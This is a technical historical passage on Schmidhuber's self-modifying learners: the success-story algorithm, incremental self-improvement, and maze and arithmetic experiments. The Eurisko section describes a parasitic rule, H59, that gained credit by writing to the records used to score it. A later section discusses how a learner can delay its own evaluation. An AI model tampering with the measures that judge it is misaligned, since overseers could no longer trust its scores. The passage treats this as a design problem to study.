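The 1993 papers contain no experiments. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, Schmidhuber called the design a "thought experiment" intended to show that such networks are possible. He argued that a recurrent network with enough units, and enough time steps between inputs, can imitate any calculation that an ordinary computer completes in a fixed number of steps, including any such method for turning weights and errors into weight changes. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent would find them.

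There were good reasons to doubt that it would. Schmidhuber expected the error to have many local minima, points where gradient descent stops because every small change to the weights makes the error worse, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. The algorithm also needed a lot of computation, because it had to track how each starting weight affected each current weight. For the network with 1,200 connections, that meant 1.44 million quantities at every time step, and doubling the connections would quadruple that number.

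Schmidhuber's main criticism of his own algorithm was that it depended on fixed training sequences. He suggested comparing the final weights of each sequence with the best found so far and keeping them if they did better. But he would have preferred a learner that divided a continuous stream of experience into useful parts by itself. In 1994 he called gradient descent unsatisfactory as the top level of such a system. It requires sequences that can be repeated, so in general it cannot take the learner's whole history into account.

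Almost thirty years passed before anyone tested the idea at scale. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022), Irie, Schlag and colleagues noted that there had been "few if any practical studies" since the 1990s. Their network changes many weights at once instead of addressing them one by one, and it computes its own learning rates for these changes. As in 1993, gradient descent trains only the starting weights.

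They trained the network on six video games together and tested it on new levels. It scored 20.0 on a normalised scale, compared with 15.3 for a nearly identical network that could not modify itself. The score fell to 16.1 when they wiped the network's changes at regular intervals during training and testing, so changing weights during play was clearly useful.

It is less clear that the network gained from being able to change how it changed its weights. To test this, Irie and colleagues included a system called DeltaNet, in which one set of weights, fixed after training, reprograms another. DeltaNet scored 18.6 on the games, and the 1.4-point difference between the two systems is smaller than the variation between runs. When they had to learn new kinds of image from a single example of each, both systems got 47.0% right. The self-referential network did better when the images suddenly switched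 to a different collection, getting 53.3% of the new images right against DeltaNet's 50.4%. Being able to adjust its own way of learning ought to help in that situation, but the advantage was modest. The researchers left tests of self-improvement itself for later work, and warned that the network's changes are not guaranteed to keep serving the objective it was trained for.

### Schmidhuber's criticism of Eurisko

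In a footnote to his 1994 report, revised in January 1995, Schmidhuber acknowledged that Eurisko had discovered heuristics for discovering heuristics. But he thought that Eurisko and all the other earlier systems he knew of had at least one of two faults. Either they were quite limited, because many essential parts of their behaviour could not be modified, or they lacked a convincing global credit assignment strategy. He did not say which fault Eurisko had.

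Taken literally, the complaint about unmodifiable parts does not fit Eurisko well. Lenat had made even the control loop editable, and he later protected some code because the rules had too much access. Schmidhuber's own 1994 learner was more restricted, since it could change only the probabilities of its instructions.

The complaint is stronger if it is about what Eurisko could usefully modify. The program could access nearly all of itself but could improve only a much smaller part. According to Lenat, it succeeded at automatic programming only when it modified functions stored as units, and about half of its own functions had no unit.

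The complaint about credit assignment is stronger. Eurisko's heuristics adjusted one another's Worth, but no procedure checked whether a change improved the program's overall performance. Lenat's morning reviews partly made up for this, but protecting code from the rules did not.

The two explanations are compatible, because Lenat's concerns what the rules could access and Schmidhuber's concerns what the scores measured. A parasitic rule like H59 benefited from both weaknesses, because it could write to the records and there was no independent measure of progress to check them against. Schmidhuber's remedy also included some of Lenat's. In incremental self-improvement, his 1994 scheme, the policy selects the instructions that change it but cannot change the procedure that evaluates those changes.

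This remedy requires a reward from outside the learner, and Eurisko did not always have one. In the fleet game, the results of simulated battles did not depend on any rule's Worth. In mathematics, a global credit assignment strategy would have had to rely on a person's judgement or on Eurisko's own, which its rules could corrupt.

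## How the success-story algorithm judges self-modifications

Schmidhuber developed the success-story algorithm (SSA) to address the lack of global credit assignment in Eurisko and in his own thesis. SSA is a fixed procedure that undoes policy changes not followed by faster reward, regardless of what the changes are. In their 1997 paper, Schmidhuber and colleagues presented a general form of SSA that works with any method of changing a policy, then combined it with a learner that chooses its own changes.

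### A single life

The learner has one life, which runs from time 0 to time T. The clock includes time spent on learning and never resets, even when a robot finishes one maze and starts another. R(t) is the total reward the learner has received by time t, and individual rewards can be negative.

The learner always aims to earn reward faster over the rest of its life than it currently does, but measuring its current rate requires a starting point for the average. Suppose a robot finds the goal about once every 500 steps, with a lot of luck involved. Its average over the last 100 steps will usually be zero, while its average since it started includes the time before it had learned anything. No single window suits every task. SSA therefore uses the times of its own earlier checks as starting points, and keeps only the times since which the learner has earned reward faster.

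### Saving, checking and undoing

SSA keeps its records on a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes entries only at the top. Some entries are copies of parts of the policy, saved just before the learner changed them. The others are tags, each recording the time of a check and the total reward up to then.

The learner repeats this cycle throughout its life:

1. It chooses and carries out actions according to its policy until a check is due or until it chooses an action that will change the policy.
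2. If a check is due, the program calls SSA.
3. If the chosen action will change the policy, the program copies the parts that are about to change onto the stack, then carries out the action.
4. The cycle starts again, unless the learner's life is over.

A call to SSA works as follows:

1. Let t be the current time. If there are no tags on the stack, put the tag (t, R(t)) on top and end the call.
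2. Otherwise, read the topmost tag, (t′, R(t′)), and the next tag below it, (t″, R(t″)). If there is no tag below, use the start of life, when time and reward were both 0.
3. Compare the average reward since t′ with the average reward since t″. If

   (R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″),

   put the tag (t, R(t)) on top and end the call.
4. If not, take off all the saved copies above the tag for t′ and use them to restore the policy as it was at t′. Then remove that tag as well and go back to step 1.

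A tie counts as a failure, so SSA undoes a change that makes no difference to the reward. It undoes the latest changes first, so it cannot remove an early change while keeping the later ones. As written, it never undoes changes the learner made before the first call, because there is no tag beneath them.

### The success-story criterion

Suppose a call to SSA has just compared the last pair of tags and is about to add a new one. Let t₁ be the time in the lowest tag on the stack, t₂ the time in the next one up, and so on to t_V, where V is the number of surviving tags. The success-story criterion is

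R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < … < (R(t) − R(t_V))/(t − t_V).

Each term is the learner's average reward per unit of time from some starting point to the present. The first term starts at the beginning of the learner's life, the next at t₁, and the last at the most recent surviving tag. The criterion holds if the average rises every time the starting point moves forward to the next surviving tag.

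If no tags have survived, the criterion holds automatically because there is nothing to compare. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* calls this the trivial case. A learner could therefore satisfy the criterion by never changing its policy, so the criterion is useful only if something else makes the learner keep trying changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy turns left at a certain junction with probability 0.25. The learner raises this probability to 0.40 at time 150, 0.52 at time 250 and 0.616 at time 350. The program calls SSA at times 100, 200, 300 and 400, when the total reward is 10, 30, 60 and 65. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume undoing a change takes no time.

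At time 100 the stack is empty, so SSA adds the tag (100, 10). At time 200 the average since that tag is 20/100 = 0.2, compared with 30/200 = 0.15 since the start of life, so SSA keeps the tag and adds (200, 30). At time 300 the average is 0.2 since the start of life, 0.25 since time 100 and 0.3 since time 200. Each average is higher than the one before it, as the full criterion requires, so SSA keeps both tags and adds (300, 60).

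Just before the call at time 400, the stack looks like this, from top to bottom:

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Left turn: 0.52 | The probability before the change at time 350 |
| Tag (300, 60) | The check at time 300 |
| Left turn: 0.40 | The probability before the change at time 250 |
| Tag (200, 30) | The check at time 200 |
| Left turn: 0.25 | The probability before the change at time 150 |
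| Tag (100, 10) | The check at time 100 |

The learner has earned only 5 since time 300. SSA now makes three comparisons:

| Tag | Average since the tag | Average since the tag below, or since birth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5/100 = 0.05 | 35/200 = 0.175 | Fails; the left turn goes back to 0.52 |
| 200 | 35/200 = 0.175 | 55/300 = 0.183 | Fails; the left turn goes back to 0.40 |
| 100 | 55/300 = 0.183 | 65/400 = 0.1625 | Survives; the left turn stays at 0.40 |

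SSA then adds the tag (400, 65) and ends the call. The stack still holds the saved value 0.25, so a later call can undo the change made at time 150 too. The criterion is now 0.1625 < 0.183.

SSA undid the change made at time 250, although the learner had its best hundred steps between times 200 and 300. SSA measures every average up to the present, so the poor results after time 300 also counted against that change. The change at time 350 may have been the only cause of those results, but undoing it did not remove them from the total.

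### Why it is enough to compare two tags

The criterion puts all the surviving averages in order, but SSA compares only two at a time. This works because the average since the lower tag covers both the time between the tags and the time since the upper tag. The average since the upper tag is therefore higher exactly when the learner has earned reward faster since that tag than between the two tags.

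In the example, the tag at 300 had to beat a rate of 0.3, the learner's rate between times 200 and 300. The tag at 200 had to beat 0.2, and the tag at 100 had to beat 0.1. From these rates one can work out what SSA would have done at time 400 for any total reward:

| Total reward at time 400 | Changes that SSA undoes |
|---|---|
| More than 90 | None |
| More than 70 and up to 90 | The change at 350 |
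| More than 40 and up to 70 | The changes at 350 and 250 |
| 40 or less | All three |

The last row would require negative rewards, since the total was already 60 at time 300.

SSA adds a tag above another only after checking that the learner earned reward faster in the latest stretch than in the one before. The surviving stretches are therefore already in order from slowest to fastest, so if the newest stretch beats the one just before it, it beats them all, and SSA needs to make only that one comparison. Schmidhuber had used the same shortcut in 1994. On a graph of total reward against time, the surviving tags are the corners of a line that gets steeper at each corner.

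A tag that survives one call can still fail at a later one. If the learner in the example earned nothing more after time 400, its average since time 100 would keep falling, and at time 650 it would no longer exceed the average since birth. The first call at or after that time would undo the change made at time 150. Until a call undoes a change, the learner acts as if what has worked so far will keep working.

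### A fixed learning method under SSA

SSA does not specify how the learner produces its changes. The action in step 3 of the cycle could be a training algorithm for a neural network, a form of Q-learning or a statistical analysis of past events. SSA counts the time these methods take, so a slow method has to bring in more reward to justify its use.

In the maze experiments, Schmidhuber and colleagues used a single powerful action based on Levin search, a method for finding short, fast programs. Levin search works in phases numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each phase considers only programs whose probability is at least 1 divided by the phase number, and gives each one running time in proportion to its probability. With the researchers' settings, a program with a probability of 1/8 first runs in phase 8, for up to 200 steps.

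If the search finds a program that reaches the goal, the learner uses the plain learner's formula with a fixed γ to raise the probabilities of that program's instructions. This makes similar programs easier to find next time, which helps only if the next goal needs a similar program. With SSA added, the learner calls SSA after each search, saves the probabilities it is about to change, and then applies the formula. SSA can undo the formula's effects but doesn't change the formula itself. The learner cannot control when or how it changes its policy.

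### Incremental self-improvement

The 1997 version of incremental self-improvement, in which the policy itself selects the instructions that change it, stores the policy in a row of program cells. Each cell has a set of probabilities, one for each whole number it might produce. Separate work cells hold ordinary data, including inputs from the environment. For an experiment on learning arithmetic functions, the researchers used 50 program cells and seven instructions:

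| Number | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add | Adds the contents of two work cells |
| 1 | Sub | Subtracts one work cell from another |
| 2 | Mul | Multiplies the contents of two work cells |
| 3 | Mov | Copies one work cell to another |
| 4 | JumpHome | Returns to the first program cell |
| 5 | IncProb | Raises one probability in the policy |
| 6 | EndSelfMod | Ends a self-modification |

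A pointer marks the current program cell. The program draws a number at random, using that cell's probabilities, and reads it as an instruction. It then draws the instruction's arguments from the cells that follow. For example, if it draws 1, 4, 2 and 6, it subtracts the contents of work cell 2 from those of work cell 4 and puts the result in work cell 6. The 6 is an address here, but at the start of an instruction it would mean EndSelfMod.

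The policy thus consists of 50 × 7 = 350 probabilities, all of which start at 1/7.

#### IncProb and the minimum probability

IncProb is the only instruction that can change the policy. It takes three arguments, a, b and c, and raises the probability of the number c in program cell 7a + b by 15%. It then rescales all seven probabilities in that cell to add up to 1. The address uses two arguments because a single number from 0 to 6 could address only seven cells.

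For example, IncProb(4, 0, 5) raises the probability that program cell 28 will produce a 5. The first time the learner executes it, this probability rises from 0.143 to 0.161 and the other six probabilities fall to 0.140. It takes 29 repetitions to push the probability above 0.9. In this experiment each instruction takes up four cells, so cell 28 starts an instruction, and a 5 there means IncProb. The change therefore makes the learner more likely to modify its policy whenever the pointer reaches cell 28. If IncProb(4, 0, 5) itself came from cell 28, it has made its own repetition more likely.

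The learner can change the arguments as well as the instruction. By raising probabilities in cells 29, 30 and 31, it can alter which part of the policy an IncProb at cell 28 will change. No instruction lowers a probability directly, but raising one probability in a cell lowers the others in that cell.

No probability can fall below 0.001, so with seven numbers per cell, the highest possible probability is 0.994. Even if an instruction and its three arguments each have this probability, the learner selects all four only 97.6% of the time and does something else about one time in 42. But the minimum also prevents the learner from making IncProb so unlikely that it never changes its policy again, which keeps it from staying permanently in the trivial case of the criterion.

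Schmidhuber and colleagues argued that such a learner "cannot help getting better", because it will keep making and undoing changes until some meet the criterion. They assumed that the environment and the instructions allow changes that speed up reward in the long run, and they did not estimate how long it would take to find them.

#### EndSelfMod and the timing of checks

A self-modification usually needs more than one IncProb. A self-modification sequence begins with the first IncProb after the learner starts running or after a call to SSA, and lasts until the learner executes EndSelfMod. It can include any other instructions, such as arithmetic or movements. SSA does not interfere during the sequence, so the learner can finish a set of changes that help only in combination.

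EndSelfMod temporarily switches IncProb off. The learner keeps acting with its new policy but can't change it until it has received the number of non-zero rewards set by EndSelfMod's argument. The program then calls SSA, and IncProb works again. Since the argument comes from a program cell like any other, the policy influences how long each trial period lasts. The experiment with arithmetic functions, however, used a fixed number of five rewards.

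The trial period partly solves the problem of delayed reward by giving some reward time to arrive before the program judges a change. The right length depends on the task. If reward is mostly a matter of luck, five rewards are weak evidence of how good a policy is, but a long trial of a bad policy wastes a lot of time.

Schmidhuber (2011) writes in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that the learner "automatically learns to extend self-evaluations until the collected reward statistics are reliable". Nothing in the system calculates reliability, so this can happen only indirectly. Short trials let the learner keep more changes that only looked good by luck, and these reduce later reward. A self-modification that makes longer trials more likely might then survive because the learner receives more reward after it. This is plausible, but the learner has to come across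 such a modification, and the benefit has to show up in the reward.

### How the 1994 version judged changes

In Schmidhuber's 1994 report, the unmodifiable top level applied the same criterion but checked it much more often. When no self-modification was in progress, it compared the latest two averages after every instruction and undid the most recent self-modification as soon as its average was no longer the higher of the two.

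Each saved copy itself recorded the time, the total reward so far, the program cell concerned, its old probabilities and where on the stack the current self-modification began. The program measured average reward from the moment the learner started making the changes, so the time spent computing a self-modification also counted against it.

EndSelfMod had a different effect in this version because it started the checks immediately. Suppose the learner has earned 0.2 per step since it began its last surviving self-modification. It starts a new one, spends 50 steps on it without reward, and then earns 0.25 per step. The average since the start of the new self-modification doesn't rise above 0.2 until more than 200 steps later. If the learner executes EndSelfMod before then, the top level immediately undoes a real improvement.

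The learner therefore had to wait for enough reward before running EndSelfMod, though it could carry on with normal actions while it waited. In one of the 1994 tasks, reward arrived every 1,000 time steps. A self-modification that began and ended between two rewards had an average reward of zero, so the algorithm would undo it.

The learner could not put off judgement indefinitely either. In these experiments, each instruction had a probability of at least 0.001 in every program cell, so EndSelfMod would come up after at most 1,000 instructions on average, however unlikely the learner had made it. The 1997 version has no such limit. The length of its trial period depends on when rewards arrive, so a bad change can last a long time if rewards are rare.

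A later version of incremental self-improvement, which *Neural Networks* received as a manuscript in March 2019, checks at yet another point. The three versions compare as follows:

| Version | When the program judges a self-modification |
|---|---|
| 1994 | After every instruction, once the learner has executed EndSelfMod |
| 1997 | After a set number of non-zero rewards following EndSelfMod |
| 2019 | When the learner executes EndSelfMod |

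*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) adds a neural network that helps the learner interpret what it senses. In one form, the learner can change the network's weights and add units or connections. The program saves these changes on the stack, so SSA can undo them like changes to the policy. In another form, the learner can run a standard training procedure on a larger network. The program doesn't save the results of this training, on the grounds that the procedure already evaluates its own updates, so SSA can't undo them. The 2019 design also doesn't count computation as time, so the learner doesn't need to gain more reward to make up for time spent computing. That requirement was one of the main features of the original.

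The instructions for changing the policy were also more flexible in 1994. IncP could raise a probability by a small or large amount, and DecP could lower one. With DecP set to 80, for example, a probability of 0.25 falls to 0.20, and the other three, also at 0.25, each rise to 0.267. Neither instruction had any effect if the change would have taken any probability below the minimum. A third instruction, GetP, copied a probability into a work cell as a whole number, so that the learner could use its current policy in its calculations.

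Schmidhuber had found direct measurements of processor time unreliable, so he counted operations instead. Any operation that involved all the probabilities of a program cell counted as one time step, whether the program was choosing an instruction, choosing an argument, or saving or restoring a cell. Because restoring a cell took time, undoing one self-modification slightly lowered the average of the one below it and could cause that one to fail too.

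### What the learner can change and what stays fixed

The learner has wide control over how it changes its policy, but not over the standard that decides which changes survive:

| Part of the system | Can the 1994 learner change it? | Can the 1997 learner change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of instructions and arguments | Yes, with IncP and DecP | Yes, with IncProb |
| When and where it changes a probability | Yes | Yes |
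| Size of a single change | Yes, with 99 settings | No, always 15% |
| Timing of checks | Yes, by delaying EndSelfMod | Yes, through EndSelfMod and, unless fixed, its argument |
| Contents of the work cells | Yes | Yes |
| What each instruction does | No | No |
| Minimum probability | No | No |
| Clock and total reward | No, except by earning reward | No, except by earning reward |
| Saved copies on the stack | No | No |
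| The comparison and the undoing | No | No |

Eurisko's parasitic rule H59 gained its score by writing to the records that the program used to assign credit. Neither version of incremental self-improvement has an instruction that writes to the total reward or the stack. The 1994 learner could read the time and the number of stack entries from special input cells, and it could have used the number of entries to detect that the top level had undone something. Schmidhuber also planned instructions for reading the saved entries but had not implemented them.

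The learner has some influence over the judging through EndSelfMod. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledged that a self-modification sequence can temporarily protect the learner from evaluation. The sequence can delay a check but not change its result, and a delay that brings little reward lowers the average reward by which the sequence is judged.

In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber suggested that a human teacher who considered the current policy valuable might stop the top level from undoing the changes behind it. He also suggested that if the stack filled up, which never came close to happening in his experiments, the program could overwrite the oldest entries. The top level could then no longer directly restore the probabilities stored in them, but the learner might still bring them back through new self-modifications.

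When SSA undoes a self-modification, it restores only the policy's old probabilities. If the modification led the learner to overwrite its work cells or move an object, those effects remain. Suppose a robot uses a work cell to remember which way it last turned, and a bad self-modification leads it to overwrite that cell with some other number. After SSA undoes the modification, the robot follows its old policy but reads the wrong number, and may take a wrong turn. Schmidhuber accepted this, since no procedure can reverse everything a learner has done in a realistic environment. He suggested that the learner might develop its own strategies for repairing such damage, which SSA would keep if reward came in faster afterwards.

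## What the experiments of 1994 to 1997 found

Schmidhuber first tested incremental self-improvement on two small tasks. For his 1994 report, he ran each task for a billion time steps with the instructions IncP and DecP working, and for another billion with both switched off. Without them the learner could still act, calculate and jump around in its program, but it could not change its policy, so the experiment compared a self-modifying learner with one that never learned anything.

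### Writing 30 variables

In the first task, the learner had to set each of 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29, to its own number. Every 1,000 time steps, the environment gave a reward equal to the number of correct variables and then reset all 30 variables to zero. The learner had 19 instructions, all equally likely at first, and only one could write to a variable.

Over its life, the learner without self-modification earned a total reward of 1.41 million, while the self-modifying learner earned 18.7 million. The maximum was 30 million, which only a program that knew the answer from the start could reach. Both totals include some free reward, because resetting variable 0 to zero gave it the correct value. This free reward makes up about 1 million of the lower total. Subtracting 1 million from each total leaves about 0.41 million and 17.7 million, a 43-fold difference.

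The average reward rose from 1.4 to 10.5 in the first 1% of the learner's life and reached 23.7 by the end. Progress was uneven in between. After 109 million steps, the learner got 21 variables right, and it did not beat that record for almost 100 million more steps. It then reached 23, 24, 25 and 26 within 18 million steps.

Few of the learner's changes to its probabilities lasted. It made 36,729 in the first million steps and 9,045 in the second, but only 49 were still on the stack at that point. At the end of the run, the stack held 185 changes from 132 self-modifications.

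### A small maze

The second task was a maze of 9 by 6 fields, seven of them blocked. The learner could sense which of the four neighbouring fields were free, but not where it was. Each time it reached the goal, it received a fixed reward and went back to the start. The shortest route took 14 moves.

| | Without self-modification | With self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Average time steps per trial | 12,637 | 79.7 at the end of life |
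| Shortest trial | 168 | 22 |

Improvement again came in bursts. After 2.75 million steps of the learner's life, the record was 83 steps. It stayed there for the next 5.28 million steps, then fell to 32 within about 2.5 million more. When Schmidhuber made the inputs unreliable, the record stayed near 50 for more than 500 million steps, then dropped to 20 in about 100 million.

Schmidhuber compared the bursts to revolutions in science, in which one rare discovery makes a series of smaller ones possible. A record is only the luckiest trial so far, so it is a poor measure of how a policy is developing. But the number of changes on the stack also rose steadily during the first burst, from 25 to 32, which fits his interpretation.

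These results clearly show that the learner improved with experience, but not that it learned better than a conventional program would have, because Schmidhuber didn't test one. He wrote that the experiments were meant to illustrate how the system works, not to evaluate it statistically or compare it with other methods. He also warned that the choice of instructions could determine whether the computation took a few minutes or a day.

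### Levin search in a large maze

Later experiments combined SSA with Levin search. *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA* (Wiering and Schmidhuber, 1996) first tested this combination on mazes, when SSA was still called EIRA. The 1997 paper by Schmidhuber and colleagues gives the fullest account.

Leonid Levin published the method in 1973. For a broad class of problems, it takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest possible method, but that factor can be enormous. Plain Levin search starts every problem from scratch, while the adaptive version raises the probabilities of instructions that have succeeded.

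The researchers tried plain Levin search on a maze with 952 free fields and a shortest route of 127 steps. Of the nine instructions they provided, eight made the robot walk until it met a condition, such as an opening on its left, and then turn or stay facing the same way. The ninth jumped back to an earlier line a set number of times. After 97.4 million steps, the search found a four-line program that follows the shortest route by walking to the fifth opening on the left and turning left, six times in all. The program's probability was about 1 in 3.8 million, so the search could not try it before phase 4,194,304.

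For comparison, the researchers ran Q-learning. A version that was always given its exact position needed only 694,933 steps on average to solve the maze. Two versions with limited information had not solved it after a billion steps, and random search had not either.

Those two versions were weak baselines. One received as input only which neighbouring fields were blocked, the other only the last five instructions it had carried out, and neither could use the jump instruction. The maze also suited Levin search, because the long route through it repeats one short pattern. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledged that their methods offer little advantage in simple mazes where the learner's input includes its position, since efficient methods for those already existed.

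### What SSA added in a sequence of mazes

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested SSA in a maze of 23 by 23 fields with seven goals at increasing distances from the start. The learner first had to find the nearest four goals ten times. The researchers then added the fifth goal for ten more rounds, then the sixth and then the seventh. Plain Levin search needed 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals once.

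The experiments compared adaptive Levin search with and without the success-story algorithm (SSA). In one version, the learner's probabilities were reset whenever a goal was added, and in the other, the learner kept them.

| | Adaptive search alone | With SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps, probabilities wiped | 1.67 million | 1.05 million |
| Total steps, probabilities carried over | 1.82 million | 0.87 million |
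| Changes still in force at the end, wiped | 377 | 61 |
| Changes still in force at the end, carried over | 996 | 63 |

Without SSA, the learner did slightly worse when it carried over what it had learned than when it started again. With SSA, it did better by carrying over. SSA discarded about 94% of the changes, and the rest helped more with new goals than the full set did.

One case shows how this happened. The simplest program for goal 5 had four lines:

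1. Walk until blocked, then turn left.
2. Jump back to line 1, eleven times.
3. Walk until blocked, then turn right.
4. Walk until blocked, then turn right.

After finding this program, the learner made all the program's instructions more likely. The best program for goal 6 has the same first three lines, but its last line is a jump back to line 3, three times. The learner had just made such a jump less likely in that position, and it had to change three sets of probabilities to correct this. Goal 6 would have been easier if the learner had instead found a slightly more complicated program for goal 5 that already ended in a jump to line 3.

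As time passed without enough new reward, SSA undid the changes that favoured the first program, and jumps became more likely again. In the first round with six goals, the learner that carried over its probabilities needed 85,000 steps with SSA and 192,000 without. This was SSA's largest first-round gain on any set of goals.

SSA also made the learner less sensitive to its learning rate γ. With SSA, it solved every task at every rate from 0.01 to 0.95, while the learner that carried over its probabilities without SSA worked only at small rates. The best rate rose from 0.05 to 0.2, presumably because larger changes were less risky when SSA could undo the bad ones. The lower sensitivity may matter more in practice than the shorter times in the table, which compare each method at its own best rate, because a user has to find that rate first.

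Even with SSA, carrying over knowledge slowed learning in the last round. The learner took 4,728 steps to find all seven goals, compared with 2,673 when the researchers had wiped its probabilities between sets. They blamed "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions.

This experiment is the best evidence for SSA from the period, because the researchers compared the same learner with and without it. But they used only one maze and one order of goals, and did not report how much the results varied between runs. The experiment also did not test self-modifying policies, since the learner always changed its probabilities by the same fixed formula.

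### Learning a function in stages

The learner again chose its own changes in an experiment with arithmetic. The environment put random numbers x, y and z into three work cells, and the learner had to put the value of a function of them into a fourth. The first function was x + y, the second was x + y − z, and the other three were the square, fourth power and eighth power of x + y − z. The environment introduced each function gradually, as the learner earned reward faster.

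After about 940 million instruction cycles, or 100 million trials, the learner could compute the last function almost perfectly. Its most likely program subtracted y from z, subtracted the result from x and squared the answer three times. The published probabilities imply that the learner would carry out these five instructions without a mistake about 73% of the time. A mistake used up time but did not end the trial. By then the learner had executed about 500,000 self-modifications, of which only about 200 were still in force.

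Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would need about 10^17 trials to find the last function, so the learner was about a billion times faster. Most of this advantage probably came from the order of the tasks. An instruction and its three arguments are four numbers from 0 to 6, which gives 7^4 = 2,401 possibilities. Guessing five instructions at once takes about 2,401^5, or 8 × 10^16, attempts. Each function in the sequence needs only one more instruction than the one before, so an idealised program that kept every correct instruction and guessed the next would need about 5 × 2,401, or 12,000, attempts.

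That program has an unfair advantage because its designer built in the assumption that old answers are worth keeping, while the learner had to discover this from reward. A fairer comparison, which the paper doesn't include, would give the same sequence of tasks to a learner that changes its probabilities in a fixed way.

### Two agents with keys and doors

The most complex task involved two agents in an area of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles. Each agent could see at most 50 pixels ahead. Agent A had to find a key and open a door for agent B. Agent B then had to go through the door, find a second key and open a second door, which cleared the way to the goal. The agent that reached the goal first received a reward of 5 and the other received 3, so the agents had reason both to cooperate and to compete.

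At first the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. After 130,000 trials, the average trial across four runs was 60 times shorter. Schmidhuber gave the final length as 5,000 steps in his 2017 slides. Several variants of Q-learning could not solve the task.

The result was impressive for its time because neither agent received any reward until both doors were open, and each had to adapt to the other's learning. But the designers made the task easier by giving the agents instructions for sensing a key, a door or the goal and for turning relative to them. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* points out that to provide such instructions, the designer must know in advance which objects will appear. It adds that the researchers did not publish exactly how the instructions worked, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

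### Three agents that hunt each other

Schmidhuber and colleagues also describe a pursuit game with three agents, each both hunter and prey. An agent received 1 for catching its prey and −1 for being caught. Each agent's task became harder as all three learned. The researchers report that each agent still built up a stack of changes that kept reducing its losses, and that the agents found better and better strategies for pursuit and evasion.

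A growing stack is weak evidence of better play in such a game. The rewards always add up to zero, so the agents cannot all gain over the same period. But each agent's tags can mark the ends of its own losing streaks. Suppose there are two agents, and A loses 10 points to B in the first 100 steps, wins them back in the next 100 and loses 5 in the next 50. At step 250, A's average reward per step is −0.02 since birth but 0.033 since step 100. B's is 0.02 since birth and 0.1 since step 200. Both satisfy the success-story criterion with one surviving tag each, though neither has necessarily improved. Games between late and early versions of the agents would be a better test.

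### Later attempts to repeat the results

In 2020, Schmidhuber wrote that the method "worked well in challenging experiments", although computing was 100,000 times more expensive at the time of those experiments. More computing power alone did not make a later version competitive. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* tested incremental self-improvement with SSA on ten easy and ten difficult mazes, each 13 by 13 fields. The learner could sense only the four neighbouring fields. The study compared it with a deep recurrent Q-network, a modern form of Q-learning with a neural network that can remember earlier inputs.

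| Reward rate at the end, as a share of the best possible | Easy mazes | Difficult mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental self-improvement | Just over 0.3 | About 0.02 |
| Deep recurrent Q-network | About 0.7 | About 0.4 |

In the difficult mazes, the self-modifying learner improved only early in its life of 80 million steps. It mostly learned to prefer one direction. The shortest routes took 11 to 30 steps, so 2% of the best possible rate is roughly 7 to 18 rewards per 10,000 steps. A learner that moved at random got 1 to 10.

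The neural network also used far more computing time, 40 to 50 days for a difficult maze compared with 20 to 60 hours for most of the self-modifying learners. The study did not take this difference into account. Still, the earlier successes against Q-learning were partly due to how poorly 1990s versions of Q-learning handled tasks in which the learner could not see its position.

Combining the two, by letting the self-modifying policy decide when to use the network, did better. In difficult mazes, the combination's average reward over its whole life was about as high as the network's alone. With random starting points, it also got stuck significantly less often.

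A more recent code project, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, reproduces part of SSA's benefit in a much smaller setting. The learner must find the four corners of a 5 by 5 maze, one after another. A standard gradient method changes the policy, and SSA can undo those changes. The table gives the share of attempts late in each task that reached the goal, averaged over ten runs.

| Corner | With SSA | Without SSA | Starting again for each corner |
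|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

As in 1997, SSA made it less harmful to carry over an old policy. But starting again was better still, so the project did not reproduce the finding that earlier learning speeds up later tasks. Over ten runs, the learner did slightly worse at the third corner with SSA than without it. The project's featured run is misleading on this point, because in that run the learner always succeeded there with SSA and never without it.

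The programmers also had to change SSA. Reward fell whenever the goal moved, and the original rule then undid nearly every change on the stack, so they exempted each change from testing for its first 200 steps. Because the maze is so small and the learning method is fixed, the project cannot confirm the original timings or show anything about self-modifying policies.

### Whether the learners learned to learn

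The experiments with self-modifying policies show that a learner can improve by changing its own probabilities, even when its first changes are nearly random. Schmidhuber and colleagues wrote that their learners had solved a complex task "solely by self-modifications", which is accurate because no other procedure changed the policy. But such a learner could succeed by making useful changes to its ordinary actions without getting better at choosing which changes to make.

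The main evidence that it did get better is how often the function learner executed IncProb. The frequency rose steeply soon after the start and fell towards the end. Schmidhuber and colleagues concluded from the rise that more frequent self-modification had proved useful to the learner, and from the fall that there was little left to learn. They said the graph gave only a "vague idea" of what was happening, and that it was difficult to determine how far the learner had learned to use its self-modifying instructions.

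The fall has a simpler explanation. By then, the first cells of the program almost always produced the arithmetic solution and a jump back to the start, so the learner rarely had a chance to select IncProb, whether or not executing it was still useful. The early rise is better evidence, since reward must have come faster after any change that SSA kept. But the learner was also improving its arithmetic, which could have produced the faster reward on its own.

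Even if the rise was useful, adjusting how often a program changes itself was not new. The researchers compared it to Schwefel's 1974 work, in which an evolutionary method adjusted its own mutation rates. They thought the main novelty was that the learner concentrated its changes on promising parts of the policy.

The 1994 report has more direct evidence, since Schmidhuber looked at what the surviving changes had altered. In the task with 30 variables, when the stack held 167 changes, 5 of them had altered the probability of IncP in one program cell and 8 that of EndSelfMod in various cells. Schmidhuber suggested that such changes could be interpreted as learning how to learn.

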